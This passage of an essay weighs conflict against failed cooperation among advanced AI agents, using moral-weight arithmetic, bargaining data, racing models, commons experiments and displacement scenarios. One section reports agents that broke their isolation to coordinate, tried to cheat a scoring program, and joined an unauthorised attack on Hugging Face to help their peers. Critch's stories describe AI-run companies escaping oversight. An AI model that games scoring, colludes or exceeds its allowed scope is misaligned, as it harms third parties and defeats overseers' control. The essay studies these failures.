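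A view that sets no meaningful lower limit on value may also favour extinction. *No easy eutopia* illustrates such a view by giving the best feasible future a value of 1, extinction 0 and the worst feasible future −10,000. If the future will be either the best or the worst, extinction would be better than taking the gamble when the chance of the worst is above 1 in 10,001. This is the break-even formula with k at 10,000 and the probability of the worst future in place of the threat share. Anyone who relies on such a view to put conflict prevention first therefore has to explain why it doesn't also favour extinction.

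### Averaging over moral views

Few people are certain which of these views is right. Even a modest credence in a view with a very high k might make k high on average. If someone gives a 1% chance to a view on which k is 10,000, and otherwise thinks k is 1, the average is about 101.

That result assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on both views. *No easy eutopia* warns that the choice of what to hold equal across views can matter dramatically. In its main example, an evaluator gives equal credence to three views: one that is unbounded, one with equal upper and lower limits on value, and one with only an upper limit. If extinction is worth 0 and the best future 1 on each view, the worst future is worth −1 on the first two and −10,000 on the third. With those numbers, the average harm weight varies greatly depending on what is held equal.

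| What the views agree on | Average value of the best future | Average value of the worst future | Average k |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much better the best future is than extinction | 1 | −3,334 | 3,334 |
| How much worse the worst future is than extinction | 0.67 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Different things for different pairs of views | 0.33 | −0.67 | 2 |

The last row uses a method that the essay takes more seriously. Every extra unit of suffering counts in full on both the unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. The best future is plausibly equally good on the two views with an upper limit. If both comparisons hold, the best future is 10,000 times better on the unbounded view than on the other two, so the unbounded view's upside counts for much more in the average.

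*No easy eutopia* rejects the methods in the first two rows because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using the first method would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about outcomes of a known size, which seems absurd. The essay draws no firm conclusion about which method is right, but its example shows that a small credence in a suffering-focused view isn't enough to establish a high k.

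Lexical views don't fit into this calculation. The essay covers only views on which every outcome between the best and the worst is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and a lexical view denies this for the worst suffering. Including such a view with an infinite k would make it dominate the average at any credence above zero. Most people would probably see that as a problem with the averaging, and it is hardly a convincing argument for a lexical view.

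### What this means for work on conflict

The Alignment Newsletter reviewer who commented under the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface favoured its conflict agenda if suffering risks far outweigh extinction risks, and other technical safety research if they don't. By that reasoning, the agenda is a good choice if the formula's k is very high, and less clearly so if k is only somewhat above 1.

Another commenter objected that parts of the agenda matter on a wide range of moral views. For example, many plans for safe AI keep humans involved, so it helps to know when people will believe an AI system's commitments. The reviewer still wouldn't recommend that technical work over the alternatives, but revised their comment to say that the agenda could be quite important for research on strategy.

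A different writer summarized the agenda for the newsletter and was more sympathetic. This writer thought extortion could plausibly play an important role in the worst outcomes, but worried more about AI systems that face situations unlike their training and resist correction.

According to a further comment, suffering risks might be worth working on even without a high k, because they are unusually easy to reduce. If most people mildly dislike suffering and a small group strongly opposes it, the group might persuade everyone else to prevent it. This could work for suffering that people cause through indifference, but it is less promising for threats, because a group that visibly cares about suffering more than anything else is an attractive target for extortion.

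The Center on Long-Term Risk conceded in 2021 that its case is clearer on downside-focused views, which give priority to preventing the worst outcomes. For people with other views, it cited existential risk and wasted resources, reasons that apply even to those who don't care about reducing suffering.

But these reasons concern the loss of good things, so they can't show that a conflict would be worse than losing everything of value. The losses they describe have to be weighed directly against forgone gains. If value is linear in resources, two agents who destroy a galaxy in a war lose no more value than if they had left an equally promising galaxy empty because they couldn't agree on who should settle it.

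## How much cooperation between advanced agents would add

If harm gets no special weight, the asymmetry claim depends heavily on premise 4, that agents forgo only modest gains when they fail to cooperate. At least one large form of human cooperation, international trade, does bring modest gains. *The US Gains from Trade*, by Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, reviews estimates of how much American consumers would pay to avoid losing all imports. These range from 2% to 8% of GDP.

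Imports account for about 8 cents of every dollar spent in the United States, and the loss from going without them depends on how easily Americans could replace them. If replacing $8 of imports took $10 of domestic resources, the loss would be about 2% of spending. If it took $16, the loss would be 8%. NBER's *How Large Are the U.S. Economy's Gains from Trade?*, a digest of the same research, contrasts wheat, which American farmers also grow, with minerals that come only from foreign mines.

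Suppose trade adds 5%, so that the best agreement is worth 1 and no interaction is worth 0.95. A war that destroyed a tenth of output, about the average in Federle and colleagues' data, would then do nearly twice as much damage as ending all trade.

But these estimates cover only international trade. Americans cut off from the rest of the world could still trade with hundreds of millions of other Americans. A person who cooperated with nobody would have to grow their own food and make their own medicine, and would lose nearly everything a modern economy provides. An AI agent that runs factories and can divide work among its own copies is probably more like a large country than a lone person, which favours premise 4. An agent that depends on other agents for its chips or electricity would lose more without cooperation.

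### How often people miss good deals

The trade estimates concern G, the size of a missed gain. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) provides evidence on q, how often peaceful parties miss a deal. It covers about 265,000 negotiations at American wholesale used-car auctions, where a buyer and seller exchange offers if the highest bid is below the seller's secret minimum. About 35% of these negotiations failed. In more than half of the failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, so a sale would have benefited both. The missed sales wasted 12% to 23% of the available gains.

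Private information explains some of this. A seller who would accept $5,000 has a reason to hold out for more, and a buyer who would pay $5,500 has a reason to hide it. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the two sides' possible valuations overlap, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without outside subsidy. Yet Larsen estimates that the best procedure within those limits would lose only $9 to $59 per negotiation. Actual bargaining lost $223 to $1,123 more than that, so most of the waste came from how people bargained.

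Capable agents could presumably choose better bargaining procedures, but experience alone may not reduce failed negotiations. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen (2023) analysed 14,557 eBay negotiations over 44 products. For the median product, at least 35% of the negotiations that could have benefited both sides ended without a sale. This minimum failure rate was higher for more experienced buyers. It was 10 percentage points lower when sellers had eBay automatically accept or decline offers at prices they had set in advance, although sellers who use that feature may differ in other ways.

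If AI agents missed 20% of their deals, and each deal was worth 5% of the best outcome, they would forgo 1% of the best outcome on average. A 1% chance of a war that destroyed everything would be about as bad. Under assumptions like these, premise 4 is fairly likely to be true.

### Agents with different values

Used-car dealers mostly want the same thing, money, but agents with different values may have much more to offer each other. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a race to control the first AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and imposing its values. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, each side's expected payoff is 50.

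The ecologists and welfarists could agree instead to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't need. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robot animals that don't suffer. Each side might consider this about 60% as good as winning outright, so both would get 60 for certain.

This works because the ecologists care more about some animals than others. If they valued every animal equally, losing 60% of them would leave the ecologists with 40 and the two sides with 100 in total, the same as they could expect from the race.

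The deal in this example raises the total from 100 to 120. The race destroys nothing, so this gain isn't just from avoiding a war. If the two sides ignored each other and each ran a random half of the planet, each would still get about 50. Missing the deal forfeits a sixth of the best outcome, and a war that destroyed everything would be five times as bad as missing the deal.

#### Dividing the galaxies

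The gains are much larger in an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. In it, most people want a familiar kind of utopia, and one galaxy is enough for it. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and therefore as many galaxies as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, each gets nearly everything it wants. The Milky Way has perhaps 100 to 400 billion stars, so if 10²² stars are within reach, the utilitarians give up at most about 4 stars in every 100 billion.

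Each side's gain from a deal depends on what it would have had without one. If the two sides would otherwise have raced for everything at even odds, a deal would raise each side's expected value from 50 to almost 100. If each already owned half of every galaxy, the first group would have most of what it wanted, and nearly all the gain would go to the utilitarians. If the utilitarians owned only 1% of everything, a deal could make the future almost 100 times better by their standards, because the first group would have little use for distant galaxies and might trade them for a slightly larger share of the Milky Way.

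Agents can differ in more than which places they value. Some might want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some might want resources soon, to help people alive now, while others are happy to wait. And some might accept a claim to a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled, while others want something safer. But disagreement about what will happen, a common reason for trade today, may fade as everyone gets good advice from AI.

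Agents can also gain by using the same resources for two purposes. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. Instead of dividing the resources equally, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. If each group considered this 90% as good as its own ideal, each would get 90% of the value it could get from all the resources, instead of 50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such values resource-compatible.

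#### When there is little to trade

Now suppose Alice and Bob each own half of the galaxies. Both value every galaxy equally, however many they already have, and neither cares where the galaxies are or when they get them. Alice wants to fill them with one kind of mind and Bob with another. No exchange of galaxies can make both better off. Creating a hybrid kind of mind might, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think that is unlikely if each side's ideal is very specific.

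Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who care about worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Tomasik also considers an agent that values resources in proportion to the square of their amount, perhaps because it wants to build a single enormous happy brain. It would value half of all matter only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would prefer an even chance of getting everything. He thinks such agents are rare and wouldn't want to compromise. But two of them that each owned half could double their expected value by agreeing to toss a coin for the whole.

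Linear values like Alice and Bob's may become more common. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that very rich people will run out of other things to want, and that thinking with AI help may lead more people to such values. They guess that if 1 in N people is altruistic when the bargaining happens, about 10 in N of those with roughly linear preferences will be altruists. If N is 1,000, altruists would make up about 1% of that group.

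If the altruists were right about what matters, controlled 1% of the resources and had nothing to trade, the future would reach about 1% of its potential. But none of the missing 99% would be a forgone gain from cooperation, because no deal could have recovered it. So MacAskill's low estimate of the future's expected value is weak evidence of how much agents will lose by missing deals.

#### Shared moral goals

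Even linear agents can gain a lot from cooperating if their values overlap. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but care about less than their own spending. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a dollar, and values a dollar spent on themselves at 1 and a dollar that anyone spends on ending factory farming at 0.01. Acting alone, each spends the dollar on themselves. If they all agree to spend it on ending factory farming, each gets a value of 10 instead of 1, so without the agreement they forgo 90% of the value they could have had.

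People seem to miss opportunities of this kind. Toby Ord suggested in 2008 that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate should each redirect some of their funding to a cause they both support. If the two charities' efforts cancelled out exactly, redirecting a million dollars from each would give the shared cause two million at no loss to either side. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that arranged this. He suggests that each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, or that donors may want to show their allegiance as much as change policy.

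### Deals that have to come early

Some gains disappear if agents wait. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take almost all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its units. Winning gives a utility of 4 and losing gives 0, so each country's expected utility is 2.

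A guaranteed 100 units would also be worth 2, so each country should accept any share above 100. That leaves 9,800 units, or 98% of the total, to bargain over. This surplus shrinks as it becomes clearer who would win.

| Chance that the US wins | Surplus from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 8.8% |

Suppose the odds are even today, and tomorrow's news will give one side a 90% chance of winning. Waiting for the news would cut the surplus from 98% to about 60%, whichever side it favoured. In this model, waiting never raises the expected surplus, whatever the starting odds. Once one side is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to share.

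The percentages overstate the deal's benefit. Splitting 10,000 units creates no new resources, so an evaluator who values each unit equally, whoever holds it, would see no gain. On the countries' own utility scales, an even split raises the total from 4 to about 7.4, so the forgone gain is 46% of the best outcome. Part of that forgone gain may be an avoided conflict loss, since each country in the example starts with 10 units and the loser ends up with 1. Forethought also gives impartial reasons to favour the deal, including that two powers with different values might later trade, whereas a single autocrat could impose one set of values on everyone.

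In the same essay, deals between individuals bring smaller gains. In one example, Annie and Bob will each receive either 100 units of resources or 10, with equal probability. Annie doesn't mind risk, but Bob does. They agree that he will give her 30 units in the good case and she will give him 8 in the bad case. The deal raises Annie's expected resources from 55 units to 66. It also raises the guaranteed amount that Bob would value as much as his uncertain prospects, from 31.6 units to 35.5.

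Agents can gain more from moral bets. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that her resources would do 100 times as much good because a particular moral theory is true. If she buys the right to Ben's resources in the event that the theory is true, she nearly doubles her expected impact. She can't do much better if Ben is her only trading partner and no richer than she is, but in a large market she could increase her expected impact about ninefold.

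#### Making agreements temporary

Agents who commit early might not yet understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

One safeguard is to give the agreement an end date. The United States and China could divide only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, and promise to negotiate again before the period ends. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent would be.

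But an early deal is valuable because it settles matters before anyone knows who will be stronger. If one side has pulled ahead when the agreement expires, it can demand better terms, and much of the original gain disappears. Knowing this, both sides might race to be ahead by then. Forethought also suggests capping the share of future resources that people can commit, perhaps at 10%, which would preserve some of the gain while limiting the damage from a bad deal.

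If two countries make a permanent agreement, the side that pulls ahead will be tempted to break it. Each country could hand enforcement to AI systems that would uphold the terms even against the country that built them. Each would still need a way to check that the other's systems worked as described. The essay is unsure whether such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not.

Distance gives agents another reason to reach agreements early. Tomasik calculates that one round of talks would take about 110 million years in a civilisation spread across a group of galaxies 110 million light years wide. Dividing the territory before sending out the first probes would be much easier. But that agreement would have to bind the probes' descendants for billions of years, and he doubts that AI systems could keep their goals stable for that long.

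#### Abundance and the temptation to fight

According to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the prospect of vastly greater resources can weaken the incentives for conflict even when dividing those resources is a zero-sum game. One reason, under the logarithmic model, is that a gamble to take everything requires better odds as the total grows. Suppose a country can keep half of the total or gamble on taking all of it, and will end up with 1 unit if it fails. It should gamble only if its chance of success is above about 85% when the total is 100 units, or above about 92% when the total is 10,000.

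For a country with linear values, the threshold is about 50% regardless of how large the total is. The agents with the least to gain from trade may therefore be the most tempted to fight, which would support the asymmetry claim.

### Who gains from cooperation

The gains described so far all go to the agents who make the deal. In the power-sharing model, the United States and China divide all future resources, and no other country gets any. Tomasik accepts that bargains will reflect the parties' power in this way. The wild animals in his example have no say, and a deal helps them only because the welfarists might have won the race.

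Those without power can still do well if someone with power cares about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if most people are indifferent to the welfare of digital minds, and improving it is cheap, a minority who care could pay the rest to improve it. But if only a handful of people have power, perhaps none of them will care. A majority that slightly prefers the alternatives could also vote to ban something a minority values enormously.

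Agents can also cooperate to harm someone else. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and started looking for ways to cheat the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

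The agents cooperated well. They divided the work, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

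The agents gained little from the attack because they had not found a general way to fool the scoring program by the end of the period METR studied. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

If the agents had failed to organise, everyone else would have been better off, but an evaluator who counted only the agents' payoffs would have recorded a forgone gain. The attack was also a conflict between the agents and Hugging Face, and it resulted from successful cooperation. Making agents generally better at working together could therefore increase losses from conflict as well as gains from cooperation.

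### A few per cent or most of the future

The examples imply very different break-even points. In the table, the best agreement has a value of 1, and a war is assumed to destroy everything but cause no further harm.

| Example | No-interaction point | Forgone gain | Break-even ratio of wars to missed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large economy for which foreign trade adds 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1/19 |
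| Deep ecologists and animal welfarists | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1/5 |
| Two groups that could share a society 90% as good as each one's ideal | 0.56 | 0.44 | 4/5 |
| Utilitarians who own 1% of all galaxies, judged by their own values | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |

The gains from cooperation are a few per cent or less of the value of the future if agents can do nearly everything they want with what they already have, or if they have linear values and want incompatible things. The gains are most of that value if the agents who hold most of the resources need only a small share to satisfy themselves, and others could do far more good with the rest. They can also be that large if many agents share a moral goal that none of them would spend their own resources on alone.

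A large surplus leads to large losses only if agents often fail to reach a deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts far more reliable and negotiation take very little time and effort. If the two groups in the table's third row failed to agree only 1% of the time, they would forgo 0.4% of the best outcome on average. Agents who missed 20% of deals worth 5% each would forgo 1%.

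The last row challenges the asymmetry claim most. The utilitarians place so little value on the future without a deal that a war would destroy almost nothing they value, so to them 99 wars would do no more damage than one missed deal. A war that also prevented a deal would be only about as bad as a missed deal, unless agents deliberately created things the utilitarians considered bad.

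## Catastrophes from failed cooperation without fighting

Failure to cooperate could be catastrophic even if no one fights. Suppose two companies can't agree to slow down and test their AI systems properly, and one of them releases a system that wipes out humanity. Neither company has attacked or threatened the other, but the loss is as large as if a war had killed everyone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists unsafe development races and the economic displacement of humans among the social conditions that could lead to catastrophe. If such outcomes are likely enough, the forgone gains are not modest, and premise 4 is false.

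### Races that cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity, e, is 0 if the teams don't care who wins, and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

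Suppose Alice and Bob each lead a team, μ and e are both 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. If Alice lowers her safety level by 0.01, her chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 1 to her, so this raises her expected payoff by about 0.01. But she would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases she now faces an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers her expected payoff by 0.005. She gains more than she loses, and Bob has the same incentive.

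They keep cutting until both safety levels reach 0.5. Winning is then worth only 0.5, so another cut would gain each of them 0.005 and lose them the same amount. Neither has a reason to cut further, but the chance of disaster is now 50%. Each can expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept complete safety.

When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the safety level settles at μ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

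| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge makes things worse here because a team takes more risks when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* suggests instead that teams might race less if they knew who was ahead, since racing makes most sense when the winner is uncertain.

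The percentages depend on the assumed value of μ. If μ were 2, so that skill mattered more and corner-cutting less, Alice and Bob would choose complete safety even at full enmity, as long as neither knew its own or the other's capability. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how dangerous a real race would be, but it does show that teams can knowingly run a large risk of disaster that they would all prefer to avoid.

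In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply similar reasoning to countries. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing might assume. Two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, partly because they argue that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study AI systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. Racing also gives laws and institutions less time to adapt.

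This change raises the total forgone gain from 2 to 4, but the numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes. With these numbers, each country is also better off racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country can influence its rival's choice through deterrence and cooperation, so it shouldn't treat that choice as fixed. They are unsure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

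Some of the damage from a race could come from violent conflict. A country that fears losing might start a preventive war, or AI might make a first strike more tempting by locating an enemy's nuclear submarines. The disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model could also be an AI system's attack on people. In that case, the teams' failure to cooperate would have caused a conflict between the AI system and people, rather than between the teams.

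#### The value of an agreement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report series on hardware-enabled guarantees, ask when two powers would keep an agreement not to race. They have in mind agreements backed by AI chips with a secure processor that can prove how the chip is being used. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning a race without disaster is worth U, while losing and disaster are both worth 0. If a race ends in disaster with probability p, and the side that breaks the agreement first would win with probability w, neither side wants to break it as long as

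U(1 − p)w < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, U is 1.5 and p is 0.1. The agreement is then stable if the first to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. If U is 2, that limit falls to 56%. If U is 1.5 and the chance of disaster is above one third, breaking the agreement never pays, even for a side that is certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie give the general threshold as 1/U, but their formula implies 1 − 1/U.)

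Suppose the agreement collapses and the two sides race at even odds. Each can then expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, about a third less than before. Most of that loss would remain without the risk of disaster, because each side would expect only 0.75 even in a perfectly safe race. An evaluator who didn't care who won would count only the 10% chance of disaster.

A side with a clear lead has less reason to agree. If it has an 80% chance of winning and U is 1.5, it should agree only if the chance of disaster is above about 17%, unless the other side offers concessions. Aarne and Petrie also admit that states would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI, which makes racing more attractive than their model implies.

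Still, greater danger makes an agreement easier to keep in this model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also know the risks, but they have no agreement. How often races end in catastrophe may therefore depend more on whether agents can check their rivals' actions than on whether they understand the danger.

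### Overuse of a shared resource

Agents can also ruin a resource they all depend on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that share a daily pool of credits for online services. An agent that holds back may just leave more for the others to use up.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five language-model agents fished a simulated lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to a limit of 100 in the basic version. If each agent takes 10 fish a round from a full lake, 50 are left and the lake refills, so the group can catch 600 fish in 12 rounds. If each takes 15 in the first round, only 25 are left, and these become 50. If each then takes 10, the lake is empty and the group has caught only 125 fish, losing nearly four fifths of its possible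 catch without any fighting.

Language models often make this mistake. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Rehm adapted that paper's simulation to test eight newer models, and let some groups write and vote on binding rules. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with this power lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

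When the lake shrank until it could sustain only 28 fish a round for five agents who together needed 35, the rates were 0% and 2.5%. No fishing agreement could then have fed everyone indefinitely. Some groups proposed removing a member so the rest could survive, but usually voted it down. Groups that started with a reserve of 100 units, which they could vote to share out, survived without starvation in 27.5% of runs.

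*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer evidence of an avoidable failure. Four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model drew electricity from a shared reserve that refilled fastest at a moderate level. Each agent was told to protect its own supply, and the agents couldn't communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when demand didn't exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they drew too much early on, and by rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below its most productive level, which hurt their own later supply.

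Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that even purely self-interested ideal agents would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round 95% as much as the one before. The models behaved as if they valued the future much less than that. Equally selfish but more far-sighted agents might therefore avoid the problem. Agents could also copy the monitoring, quotas and escalating penalties that human communities have used to sustain fisheries and pastures.

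These experiments are weak evidence that failed cooperation could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts accepts that AI could worsen such dynamics, but says it might equally improve them. It knows of no case in which these dynamics threatened humanity's existence. Overusing a resource would be comparable to a world-destroying war only if agents used up something like the atmosphere.

### Gradual displacement

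*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which failed cooperation leads to catastrophe without fighting. In one, companies adopt AI software that can do managers' jobs, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they no longer need anyone else. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they are doing harm. Countries with strict rules relax them or lose business to countries without them. By the time everyone realises that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the companies are too well defended to stop. They gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

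In Critch's variations of the story, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks keep up with the automated companies instead of falling behind, but the ending is the same. Critch argues that competitive pressure drives the process, so fixing or shutting down any one company or AI system might not stop it.

In a faster version, three AI-run organisations start covering the Earth with factories. To avoid conflict, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. This prevents the kind of conflict that worries the Center on Long-Term Risk, at least for a while, but humanity still dies out.

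*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument, which doesn't depend on any AI system seeking power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses have to make things that workers want and can afford. If AI does the work, people lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

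In the milder version, people become richer than they are today but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In the worse version, they can't afford land, energy or food. Even the milder version could mean losing most of the future's value, if that value depends on people deciding how to use resources.

#### Ordinary misalignment?

Commenters on Critch's stories objected that the stories describe ordinary misalignment of individual AI systems. They argued that an AI manager that really served its company's shareholders wouldn't let them suffocate. It would warn them and work as hard to secure oxygen as other companies work to secure electricity.

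Serving people doesn't have to make a company uncompetitive either. If one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year, while another spends 1% of its profits on people's needs and grows by 9.9%, the second will be only about 9% smaller after a century.

Critch replied that regular meetings with an AI manager would hold a company back much more early on, when companies are racing to automate. The company's board would therefore tell the manager to stop consulting the board. Every board would want the others to slow down too, but they would fail to agree on it. One commenter answered that a manager that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is a perfect example of a misaligned system.

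Another commenter thought governments would step in, because a few of them control a large share of the world's economy and honest AI advisers would tell them that everyone was about to die. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century.

The commenters seem right about the extinction stories, since it's hard to see how AI systems that served their owners well would let all those owners die. But as some of the commenters accepted, competition can explain why companies release misaligned systems, and that is a race like Alice and Bob's. The objection is also weaker against the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which people lose influence even though AI systems do what they ask.

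Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, and that they assume people won't organise against it. Resistance might stop the process or start a violent conflict. In one of Critch's versions, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war, so they don't. Displacement may therefore stay peaceful only if people give up resisting it.

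### A dilemma for the asymmetry claim

If conflict requires fighting or an executed threat, the losses from these three processes are mostly forgone gains. Suppose that in Alice and Bob's race, a safe AI is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, whoever wins. If they neither make a deal nor attack each other, they race, and the future is worth 0.5 on average. A deal would raise this to 1, so the forgone gain is 0.5. A war that destroyed everything would lower it to 0, which is also a loss of 0.5. Conflict is then the bigger problem only if wars are more common than missed deals.

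A race among five teams leaves a future worth only 0.2. The forgone gain is 0.8 and a war could destroy at most 0.2, so losses from war would outweigh forgone gains only if there were more than four such wars for every missed deal. A more dangerous race leaves even less for a war to destroy. The asymmetry claim therefore fails as stated if such races are likely, unless wars are even more common or have outcomes worse than the loss of everything.

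A defender of the claim that losses from conflict are larger could count these losses as conflict too, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* does with social dilemmas, where everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each has some reason not to. The claim would then be true almost by definition, because every catastrophe would count as conflict and only smaller losses would count as forgone gains from cooperation.

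The claim would still have some content, because many small losses can add up to more than one large but unlikely loss. But it would no longer be a reason to work on preventing wars and threats rather than on safety standards or fishing quotas.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's best defence is that it never relied on this division. The "cooperation failures" that its 2020 agenda aims to prevent include social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. Much of the agenda would also help with races. For example, research on credible commitments could help Alice and Bob keep a promise to be careful. This is a good defence of the agenda, but it requires giving up the claim that conflict deserves priority over other failures to cooperate.

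A defender of that priority can point to outcomes worse than extinction. A company that uses up the world's oxygen has no reason to cause further suffering, whereas someone carrying out a threat may want to cause as much as possible. Deliberate harm is therefore the most plausible route to a future worse than extinction, but competition could also produce vast suffering as a by-product, for instance if minds that suffered worked harder.

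How much this helps depends on the harm weight. A 50% chance of extinction, as in Alice and Bob's race, loses half the value of the best future. To lose as much through conflict, agents would have to spend 25% of all resources on the worst possible threats if harm counts the same as good, but only about 0.5% if harm counts 100 times as much.

To put conflict first, someone who gives harm no special weight must instead argue that advanced agents will mostly avoid disastrous races and overuse but still go to war. That is possible, since private information or an early commitment could cause a war between agents who are good at protecting a shared resource. But foresight and the ability to verify what others are doing should help with all three problems, so it would be surprising if they prevented races and overuse but did little to prevent war.

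## How likely it is that capable agents would fight

If Alice and Bob would both lose by fighting, some division of the prize is better for both than a war, and intelligent agents should be good at finding it. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. If the hypothesis is true, catastrophic conflict would be very rare however much damage it could do, which would undermine premise 5.

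The hypothesis that capable agents would avoid fighting is plausible, because AI agents could exchange far more information than human diplomats, show each other their code, or settle a dispute with a simulation. But the series of posts that includes the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) describes two ways they might still fight. AGIs might be unable to avoid conflict that harms them, or they might fight because the conflict harms only people.

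### Why agents might not settle

In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, Alice would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives Alice between 45 and 75 to fighting. At least five things could stop them from agreeing on such a split.

#### Private information

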